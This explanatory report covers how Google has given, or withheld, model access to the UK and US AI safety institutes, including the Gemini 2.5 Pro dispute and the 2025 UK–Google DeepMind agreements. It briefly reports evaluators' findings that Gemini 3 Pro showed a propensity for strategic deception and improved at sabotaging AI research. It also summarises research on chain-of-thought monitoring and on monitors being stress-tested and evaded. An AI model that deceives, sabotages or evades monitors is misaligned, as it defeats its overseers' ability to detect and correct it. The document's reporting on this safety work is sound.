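# Google and the UK and US government AI safety institutes

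## What are the two institutes, and what did Google promise them?

Britain and the United States each run a small government body that tests advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini. Both bodies date from the autumn of 2023, and both rely on AI companies, including Google, for access to their models. Google is American, but its AI research division, Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is based in London, so the company has had reason to deal with both governments from the start.

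Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute (here "the UK institute") on 26 October 2023. The government published its functions on 2 November, the last day of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Both dates come from *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, to a House of Lords committee. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team with an initial £100 million. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, it moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet.

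The American counterpart ("the US institute") followed on 1 November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It has since changed its name twice. Most documents still call it CAISI, but NIST's current page is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK institute receives.

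### What the institutes do, and what they could not demand

The clearest early account of the testing is the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that ministers presented to Parliament. It defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, with no pass or fail at the end. Testers try to find out how much a model would help a malicious person commit cybercrime, run a disinformation campaign or acquire a weapon. They attack the model's safeguards, by hand and with automated tools, to learn what it takes to get round them. They also look for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. The paper's remaining priority is harm to society through bias, manipulation or damage to democracy. Studying this partly requires evidence from after release, such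 as usage data and incident reports. Most of the other testing can begin before the public has the model, when the developer can still respond to a worrying result by changing the safeguards or the launch date.

Ministers gave two reasons for bringing such work into government. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that involve national security also require very sensitive knowledge, which the government argued only states can apply. The paper acknowledged that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities, and said the institute would not certify any system as "safe".

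Neither institute had legal power to demand a model when it opened. The British paper said the new body was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its work would "depend on access" to the companies' systems, which the government would "seek". The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the press release that announced the American institute, set out tasks such as helping to develop testing standards and providing test environments for researchers, none of which gave it power over a company. The US institute also had no statute of its own. In June 2026 a House committee was still advancing a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* questioned whether even funding at the British level would give the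 US institute the authority its job requires.

A company therefore deals with these bodies by agreement, and it can agree to quite different things.

- **Joint standards research.** Company staff work with government scientists and others on ways to measure AI systems. NIST (2023) invited organisations into a consortium for this purpose the day after the US institute's launch.
- **Access for testing.** The company lets an institute use a model, sometimes before release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after their public release. Google was not a party; its equivalent, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dates from May 2026.
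- **Joint scientific research.** Researchers from the company and the institute study a safety problem together, as Google DeepMind and the UK institute later agreed to do.

A government can find out what a particular product can do only if it has access to test it. A company could belong to a consortium for years, or write papers with government scientists, without letting any official test an unreleased model. When a minister or a company speaks of "partnership" or "working together", they could mean any of these arrangements.

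### "Early or priority access"

Sunak (2023) announced the first public promise of access for the British government in *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June 2023. He said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, which the government wanted for safety work and research, so that it could improve its tests and learn more about the benefits and dangers of the technology. He did not name any models or dates, or explain what form the access would take.

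A company could satisfy Sunak's wording with either early or priority access. Early access suggests a model that the public does not yet have. Priority access could mean getting a model already on sale ahead of other customers, or being allowed to use it more than they can. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

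The government soon described the pledge more narrowly. In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, it said the June announcement had promised the Taskforce "priority access", omitting the word "early". It added that it would seek access for the new institute too, so officials evidently did not assume that a promise to the Taskforce passed automatically to its successor.

Google DeepMind gave its own account in October in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), after the technology secretary asked it to describe its approach to seven areas of safety. The company wrote that it was collaborating with the Taskforce on "structured model access for selected researchers" and on evaluation practice. Structured access usually means that outsiders use a model through a controlled interface, under conditions, without receiving the underlying files. Google DeepMind added that it was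 already providing such access to "one of our leading models", which it did not name, so that outsiders could build their capacity for safety research and testing.

Google DeepMind accepted a fair amount in principle in its submission. It agreed that evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, are needed both before and after release. It wrote that it used outside evaluators to widen the range of tests and ensure independence. It was also scoping tests for dangerous capabilities in biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomous replication, which is close to the list the UK institute published a few days later. It also pointed to the voluntary commitments it had made with the US government in July 2023, which included advancing safety evaluations.

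Google DeepMind was much less definite about the government's role. An internal body of senior staff, the Responsibility and Safety Council, would recommend whether a model should go ahead. The company was exploring a scheme that would sort models into risk categories before training. Possible measures for the riskier models included "disclosures to appropriate stakeholders", but it did not say who the stakeholders were. It described the access it was then giving to researchers it had chosen, but did not promise the Taskforce access to any particular future model or a test before launch.

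### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

When people speak of a promise of pre-deployment testing, they are most often referring to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which came out of the Bletchley summit. It is a chair's statement, in which Britain, as host, recorded the outcomes of a session on 2 November. The participants were ten countries, the European Union and a group of AI developers, with Google and Google DeepMind listed separately.

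The participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. They "acknowledged" that developers and others must rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. Developers were responsible for devising and conducting their own safety testing. Governments recognised that they had an increasing role in seeing that external evaluations take place for models developed in their countries, in line with local law.

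No company agreed to hand over a specific model by a specific date, or to delay a launch until a government had finished its tests. The statement also contains no procedure for handling a refusal. The closest thing to a deadline applied to Britain, whose institute was to have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due for deployment in 2024.

The statement still matters because Google joined a public acknowledgement that models need testing before deployment, in a text where governments claimed a role in external tests. Google would find it awkward to argue later that pre-deployment testing by outsiders was wrong in principle. But agreeing that such tests matter is a weaker commitment than agreeing to undergo them.

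The British government described the result in stronger terms. Its press release (UK government, 2023) announced a "ground-breaking plan" on safety testing and quoted Sunak on a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. He argued that companies should no longer "mark their own homework". Quartz reported that he said Google's DeepMind and other leading developers had agreed to "deepen access" to their frontier models, a phrase that has no equivalent in the chair's statement.

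A second release that day, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, is similarly loose about who had agreed to partner with the institute. Its summary listed Google DeepMind, the United States and Singapore among those "agreeing to partner with the institute". Further down, the government counted two agreed partnerships, one with the US institute and one with Singapore. Google DeepMind contributed a supportive quotation from its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who was "excited" by the launch and called for a collective effort on safety tests, but did not mention handing over models.

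Much of the press reported the strong version of the agreement. City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* said the UK government would test new models before release, and LBC ran the headline *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). Other reports were more careful. *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* described agreement on a principle, which is about right. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear whether the deal was voluntary or binding. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* called it non-binding and added that it was not clear which models would be tested, or when.

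The stronger version of the promise persisted. Six months later, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported as settled fact that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for pre-deployment testing. Critics who accuse a company of breaking its Bletchley promise are often relying on Sunak's description, but the statement itself gives their accusation less support.

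### The Seoul commitments

The next summit, in Seoul, produced the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated 21 May 2024. Google was one of the sixteen companies that signed up at the outset, and others joined later. The commitments are voluntary, but their wording is firmer than anything from Bletchley. The companies "undertake" to act and "will" do a series of numbered things.

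Before the following summit, in France, each company was to publish a safety framework that set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Under commitment IV, a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below those thresholds. In the preamble, the companies also pledge to follow current best practice, including "internal and external red-teaming" for severe and novel threats. This is the document's clearest promise of outside testing, though each company can choose the testers.

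In commitment I, Google and the other companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models across the life of the system. The promise is unconditional for assessment before deployment, but assessment before and during training is due only "as appropriate". Companies "should" also consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent third parties, home governments and other bodies that those governments deem appropriate. A company that receives a report from a government tester should therefore take it into account, but this wording doesn't require the company to arrange a government test. A developer could run every test in-house before launch, judge that an external one was not appropriate, and still comply with the wording of commitment I.

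The text defines "home government" as the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. That wording weakened the UK's position. The Bletchley statement had tied the role of governments to models developed "within their countries", which gave the UK a fair claim on the work of Google DeepMind, and Sunak had boasted in June 2023 that Google had chosen the UK for its whole AI division. The Seoul signatory is simply "Google". The UK institute can still take part as a third-party evaluator, or as a body that the US government deems appropriate, but Google DeepMind's presence in the UK gives the institute no special standing.

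The same definition affects how companies share confidential information. Under commitment VII, companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the earlier commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the more detailed material with "trusted actors", including home governments, again "as appropriate". The commitment does not specify who should receive what. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) takes up that question for the period before training begins. Google could count the UK institute as a trusted actor, since the list is open-ended, but the text does not oblige it to.

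Commitment VIII bears most directly on outsiders' ability to check any of this. Under it, companies will explain "how, if at all," they involve governments, academics, civil society and the public in assessing the risks of their models, and in judging the safety framework and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company can involve no government and still comply if it discloses this, but saying nothing is harder to defend. The commitment refers to governments in general, not just the home government, so Google's explanation ought to cover British testers as well as American ones. In 2025, critics cited this duty to explain when they accused Google of breaking its word over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

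## Has Google let the UK institute test its models before release?

Google says it gave the UK institute early access to Gemini 3, which it launched in November 2025. It has acknowledged that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model that spring, only after the public could use it. Nobody seems to have published access dates for earlier generations. Almost all of this evidence comes from Google, because the British government does not say which models its institute has tested.

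### The early Geminis

Google made its broadest claim in December 2025. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, which announced a new research memorandum, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that the company had partnered with the institute "since its inception in November 2023 to test our most capable models". That should include the flagship models of those two years, from Gemini 1.0 onwards, but Isaac and Larter did not list the models or say whether the institute had them before launch.

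The business magazine Fortune had reported something similar in April. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that Google had provided earlier generations of Gemini to the institute for evaluation, again without dates. Google may have provided them after launch, so neither statement establishes that the institute tested an early Gemini before its release.

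The institute's own publications do not supply the missing details. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, but it pools the results and is not intended to compare "specific models or developers". Testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tested, though some were much harder to break than others. For certain malicious requests, one of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. If Google's account is right, the testers found weaknesses in Gemini models' safeguards too, but outsiders cannot tell whether those safeguards were among the stronger ones.

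### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. It advertised the model as beating its rivals on benchmarks by "meaningful margins", so this was clearly a frontier model of the kind the Seoul promises cover. Google published no safety report. Within days it extended the model to all its free users, who numbered hundreds of millions according to TIME, and explained on X that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap".

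On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations, and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer Fortune's question about whether the UK or US institute had evaluated it, Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April. In the meantime Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had told the news site TechCrunch that there was no safety report because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already run its safety tests and would publish a model card once it had collected feedback from a limited rollout, improved the model and launched it for production.

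Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Journalists reported its length as either six or eight pages, with only a brief section on safety. Google wrote in the card that it would publish a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. A spokesperson told Fortune that such reports would come "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, worried that Google might then publish no separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave quite differently from the model they are based on.

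*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline of the affair by the activist group PauseAI, also notes that the card did not mention external testing. On 28 April, Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations to the card. The expanded card reported "significant", though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas such as hacking, and stated that Google had used "third-party external testers", without naming them. Google had published more technical reports by June, but according to PauseAI none of them identified the testers or stated whether a government had been involved.

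On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, signed by 60 parliamentarians. It now has 63 signatories from more than ten parties, including MPs, peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked it to accept that a publicly accessible model is a deployed one, to publish a timetable for its future safety reports, and to say which government agencies and outside groups had tested each released model, and when.

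Google rejected the accusation, saying it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It added that the UK institute and other outsiders help check its models for safety, and had done so for Gemini 2.5.

That was the answer Fortune had failed to get in April. Google told TIME that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release on 25 March, although a reader could easily have taken the earlier answer to mean that the institute tested the model before release. Google said it had also shared the model with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It did not say how long after the release the institute received the model, which version it received or what its testers found.

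### Did Google break its word?

Critics argue that an experimental release is still a deployment, because a person who wants the model's help with a cyberattack can get it on the first day. The parliamentarians wrote that a model anyone on the internet can use has been "deployed in every meaningful sense". The scale of the rollout supports them, since it is hard to describe a release to hundreds of millions of people as limited.

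Google can reply that it treats an experimental release as a stage of development. It collects feedback, changes the model and then launches a production version with full documentation. On that view, the institute could have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro during development, as Google's statement implied, even though it received the model after 25 March. Google also says it ran its own safety tests before the experimental release, and the Seoul text left outside evaluation to Google's judgement.

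| If "deployment" means | Date | Did the institute have the model first? |
|---|---|---|
| The experimental release | 25 March 2025 | No, by Google's own account |
| The preview release | By 16 April 2025 | Unknown, because Google has not dated the institute's access |
| General release | June 2025 | Unknown, but Google's description of testing during development suggests that it did |

Google's labels suggest there is little difference between an experimental release and a preview. In a footnote to a later version of the model card, Google renamed the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and called a newer version "Preview (05-06)". The same model had therefore carried both labels, which supports PauseAI's description of the April preview as essentially the same as the March release. If the model did not change when Google stopped calling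 it experimental, the label is a poor reason not to count the March release as a deployment.

The complaint about secrecy is stronger because it does not depend on any of these dates. Commitment VIII requires Google to explain governments' involvement, but Google did not do so at the experimental release or in the April model card. If PauseAI is right about the technical reports, Google had still not done so by the general release. It confirmed the institute's role in August, in answers to journalists, about five months after it first made the model available to the public.

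Google's best defence is that the commitment sets no deadline or format, so a late answer to a magazine still counts. The wording allows that reading, but it would let a company stay silent until the information was no longer useful, and the promise would then be worth very little. PauseAI accused Google of breaching only the "spirit" of commitment I, on assessing risks before deployment, but of "explicitly" violating commitment VIII.

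Other companies were also slow to publish. TIME noted that OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card, and that Elon Musk's xAI had published nothing on Grok 4, which it released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had similar concerns about other companies but had concentrated on Google because it was close by.

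### What outside testers could do with the model

The best evidence on the quality of the access comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In late 2025 it used the leading developers' published reports and survey answers to compare how they dealt with external evaluators.

At best, Google's testers had "black-box" access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters switched off. They could send the model prompts and read its replies, but could not inspect its internal workings. Without the filters, testers can see answers that the finished product would block, but the model may still refuse dangerous requests because its developer trained it to. OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator of GPT-5 a "helpful-only" version, which lacks both that training and the filters. With such a version, testers can estimate more directly what a determined attacker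 might get out of the model after defeating its safeguards.

The longest continuous access Google gave testers before deployment lasted between three and five weeks, compared with two to three weeks at OpenAI. Testers could send Google's models more queries than ordinary or business customers could. Google set separate caps for each partner, such as a limit on requests per minute or on daily volume. It did not log or keep testers' prompts or the model's answers, except where the two sides agreed to share them.

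The testers chose their own methods, and Google paid them for their time. The final judgement was less independent, because Google's own experts rated the severity of any harm and wrote the reports after receiving the testers' analyses and raw data.

These details may not describe the UK institute's access, because Google did not name the testers and said they included civil society and commercial organisations. Other companies disclosed more in the same comparison. OpenAI listed both government institutes and the subjects each had tested. The Future of Life Institute reported that the UK institute had received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. Confidentiality evidently does not prevent a company from naming a government tester or giving a date.

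The Future of Life Institute identified the version of Gemini as Preview 05-06. The label suggests a date of 6 May, six weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro first became available to the public. If the period of three to five weeks "before deployment" refers to that version, Google must have been counting back from the general release in June. This is uncertain because the two answers might concern different testers, but it fits Google's claim in August that the UK institute had tested the model during development.

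### Gemini 3: early access, without details

Google published a model card more quickly for the next generation, on 18 November 2025, and referred readers to it in the launch announcement, Sundar Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. In a passage signed by Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company wrote that it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". The announcement came out on the day the public got Gemini 3 Pro, so the institute's access must have begun before then. Google called this release a "preview", but the institute's access still came before release under the parliamentarians' strict definition. The passage is Google's clearest statement that it gave the institute access to a named model before the public had it.

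"Early" could still mean one day or two months before release. Google did not say what the institute had tested or whether it had raised any concerns. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) does not mention either institute or any other outside tester.

The accompanying safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers external testing in much more detail, but identifies the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". Some evaluators tried to extract help with chemical and biological weapons, and found that the model might save trained users time but gave novices little help. One evaluation used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Others looked for sabotage and deception. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, though it did not consistently succeed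 in complex attempts. They also found that it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts judged severe real-world harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at concealing what it did or at understanding its own situation.

All of these testers worked on a similar, earlier version of the model, as is normal for tests before a launch, so the developer has to show that the final version is not materially different. Google reported that it had checked this with its own capability tests.

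The UK institute may have contributed some of the findings or none. In the launch announcement, Google said the institute had "early access", but described the work of Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as "independent assessments". The institute might have tested the model for its own purposes and sent Google results that Google did not include in the report.

In January 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their models before deployment, assuming that Google had done so with Gemini 3. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the technology department, Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests or has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He neither confirmed nor disputed the assumption about Google.

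There are reasonable grounds for such a policy, since a company might be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if ministers could reveal its existence, and details of a security test could help an attacker. But the government applied the policy to a model that had been on sale for two months, and to a fact Google had already announced. As a result, Google decides what the public learns about British tests of Gemini.

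Narayan added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. Neither the institute nor its American counterpart appears to have published a report on a pre-release test of any named Gemini model.

### From Gemini 3.1 to Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the February 2026 update, again does not name either institute or any other outside tester. Google reported a full round of safety evaluations, with extra work on hacking because earlier models had crossed the alert threshold for it. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro safety report for more detail.

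Google's own rules do not commit it to a government test before each launch. In its public summary of the framework that governs these evaluations, last revised in April 2026, Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate". In a filing to the OECD, Google wrote only that it "may use additional external evaluators" if it needs their expertise.

Google changed how it released its most powerful models, starting with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026, it said it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reported that selected cyber defenders and partners got the model first, pending further safety and performance tests. Google did much the same with a stronger model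 a month later, according to Constantin's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026).

During a restricted release of this kind, government testers could examine a finished model before the public gets it. That would count as testing before deployment even by the parliamentarians' definition.

On 13 October, Google updated Argon's model card and published Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which describes the company's precautions. The full report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons-related risks, cybersecurity and manipulation, and another headed "Working with Other Third Parties". None of these headings names a government institute. As of early November, Google DeepMind's public index, *Model cards*, had no separate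 entry for Carbon.

By then the US government had also become involved in the timing of British tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies to keep their September models from the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The reported request did not concern Google, but Google is also an American company. If the policy is as general as the official claimed, the UK institute would have had to wait for the American review of Gemini 4 too, even if Google was willing to share it.

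## What changed after Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute?

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK institute on 14 February 2025, less than six weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, set out a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's scientists, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

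Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding paper, which included bias among the harms it would test for. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through other programmes. Outside experts worried about a shift from safety towards national security, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

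Some accounts overstated the change. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, reported that the institute would also stop focusing on disinformation, but the government had not said this. UK AISI's blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists later studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and how AI models persuade people. "Security" also still included the danger that AI systems escape human control. Kyle raised this danger in his letter, and in October 2026 the institute was helping to plan the response to serious incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

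No source shows that the renaming changed the institute's dealings with Google. The institute got Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release that March, but nobody has linked the delay to the new name. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from", but he announced no new power to obtain them and still described the tests as depending on partnerships with companies.

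In the February announcement, the government also said it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and science, and that it would seek more such deals with leading AI companies. Google signed one ten months later.

### The two agreements of December 2025

The larger agreement is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, a written statement of shared intent that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 11 December 2025. The parties are DSIT and the American company Google LLC, which the text calls "Google DeepMind". Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, signed for the government, and Demis Hassabis signed for Google.

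Most of this MoU concerns science and public services. In the section on security, Google agrees to exchange more technical information with the institute about what frontier models can do and how they affect the world, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. They will also do joint research, "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". The MoU runs for 36 months from the last signature and creates no financial commitments. It is voluntary and not legally binding, so Google could withdraw the access without breaching a contract.

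The MoU does not define "priority technical access". It mentions neither testing nor release dates, and the promise of access comes in a sentence about joint research. The same document offers British scientists "priority access" to Google tools such as AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. Google had already announced those tools, so "priority" in that offer cannot depend on a tool being secret or unreleased. "Technical" may imply deeper access than ordinary customers get, but the MoU doesn't specify what. Sunak had promised "early or priority access" in 2023, and the MoU uses only "priority", the vaguer term. Google may well give the institute models before launch, as it says it did with Gemini 3, but this agreement does not commit it to that.

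The other agreement, announced the same day, is a research MoU between the institute itself and Google DeepMind. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes it as part of DSIT's broader partnership with the company. Isaac and Larter, writing for Google, promised shared access to "proprietary models, data and ideas", whereas the institute mentioned only data and ideas. Google and the institute both promised joint publications. Neither announcement reproduces the MoU or gives its duration or legal status.

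DSIT, which signed the larger agreement, no longer exists. In July 2026, the UK government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption, and divided the rest of DSIT's work among other departments. The MoU has no clause about a successor. It was never binding, so it depends on whether ministers and Google still choose to honour it, and neither has announced that it has ended.

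### Reading a model's reasoning

The joint research begins with monitoring a model's chain of thought, a safety technique that both sides had already worked on. The chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that many AI models write out before they answer. A person or another AI model can read those steps for signs of deception or a harmful plan, but the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

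*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the case for the technique. Six of its authors worked at the institute, eleven at Google DeepMind, and others at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. Both sides cite the collaboration as a foundation for the research MoU, but the paper was published five months before the agreement and is a position paper rather than an experiment.

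Its central argument depends on how hard the task is, as Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain on behalf of Google DeepMind's safety team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. A model can often do an easy task without writing out its reasoning, so the steps it writes may be misleading. On a task that demands a lot of reasoning, the model needs the written steps to get the right answer, so they should contain the information a monitor is looking for. Many of the schemes that most worry safety researchers would demand that kind of reasoning.

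Shah and Farquhar report that their team confirmed the argument in experiments, where models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning. The team also devised a measure of how far the argument still applies to new model designs, which may do more of their reasoning unseen. They concede that the argument shows that the relevant information must be somewhere in the text, but not that a reader will understand it. In practice, models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human writing.

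The most concrete result of Google's cooperation with the institute came in July 2026, when UK AISI reported in *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* that it had tested a Google DeepMind monitor of AI agents' reasoning, found several weaknesses and was helping to improve it. Shah and Farquhar also mention a study with the institute on the difficulties of monitoring agents in real use. Neither post attributes this work to the research MoU, and the institute was doing similar tests for Anthropic, so Google might have received the same help without a new agreement.

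The technique may also not remain useful. In a 2026 report based partly on interviews with researchers, the UK AISI concluded that much of today's oversight of AI rests on foundations "likely to erode" unless somebody intervenes. If written reasoning stops being informative, Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even when a model is trying to get round them.

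### Wellbeing and work

Google also listed "socioaffective misalignment", a research area that the institute left out of its announcement. It occurs when a model follows a user's instructions correctly but still harms the user's wellbeing. For example, a chatbot might keep a lonely person company every evening, as asked, and the person might gradually give up seeing friends.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, a group that included researchers from the institute and Google DeepMind, developed the idea in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), ten months before the MoU. They argue that alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals, usually treats those goals as fixed. But a person who talks to the same AI system for months may come to want different things because of those conversations, so satisfying those new wants is weak evidence that the system served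 them well. Kirk and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI systems remember more about each user and do more on their behalf.

That paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own, but it identifies a gap that joint research could fill. Much of the science of how people interact with computers comes from experiments lasting a single session. To find out whether a companion chatbot is bad for people, researchers would have to follow users for much longer, and a company with detailed usage records could help them a great deal.

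The institute may have omitted the topic without rejecting it. It described the areas on its list as "initial", and *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, by Kahn (2025) in Fortune, attributed all three areas to both the government and the company. But the institute did not commit to the omitted area in its own announcement.

Both announcements include the effects of AI on work. Isaac and Larter describe a plan to simulate real-world tasks in different settings to help predict long-term effects on the labour market. Experts would check and score the tasks, and researchers would then sort them by qualities such as complexity and how well they represent real jobs. A model's success at these tasks would not by itself show how employment will change, because employers may reorganise jobs or hire more people when some of the work becomes cheaper.

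The institute and Google DeepMind do not appear to have produced a joint result in either area yet. The institute's blog index up to late October 2026 contains no announcement of a study with Google DeepMind on wellbeing or work. In February the institute published a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks, but its named partner was the government's Future of Work Unit. Ten months is short for this kind of research, particularly if it has to follow people over time.

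### Can the institute test its own research partner?

Kahn asked Google whether the institute could stay objective about a company it now does research with. William Isaac, Google DeepMind's director of responsibility, did not answer directly. He said the research agreement set up "a separate kind of relationship from other points of interaction" and dealt more with future questions than with present models. The researchers would publish their results for anyone to review. Each side would contribute people and resources, and neither would pay the other.

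These assurances about the research are useful, but they don't cover the tests. Outsiders cannot scrutinise an unpublished test of a Gemini model as they can a published paper on chatbots and jobs, and it is in such tests that a tester's reluctance to upset a partner would matter. Because no payment is involved, the institute has one less motive for leniency, but it still depends on Google's goodwill for access.

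The government's other dealings with Google strengthen the objection. In the December MoU, Google agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and to seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. Google was also helping to move old government computer systems to the cloud and had announced a £5 billion investment in Britain, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*. A damaging finding about Gemini could embarrass ministers who had promoted it to schools or civil servants. The July 2026 reorganisation did not separate the institute from these dealings, because it moved both the institute and the officials responsible for public-sector AI to the Cabinet Office.

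Google's ties with the UK government have multiplied since the institute was renamed. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory to defend against biological threats, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are among its supporters, according to 24matins' *OpenAI, Anthropic et DeepMind rejoignent l’effort britannique pour la biosécurité* (2026).

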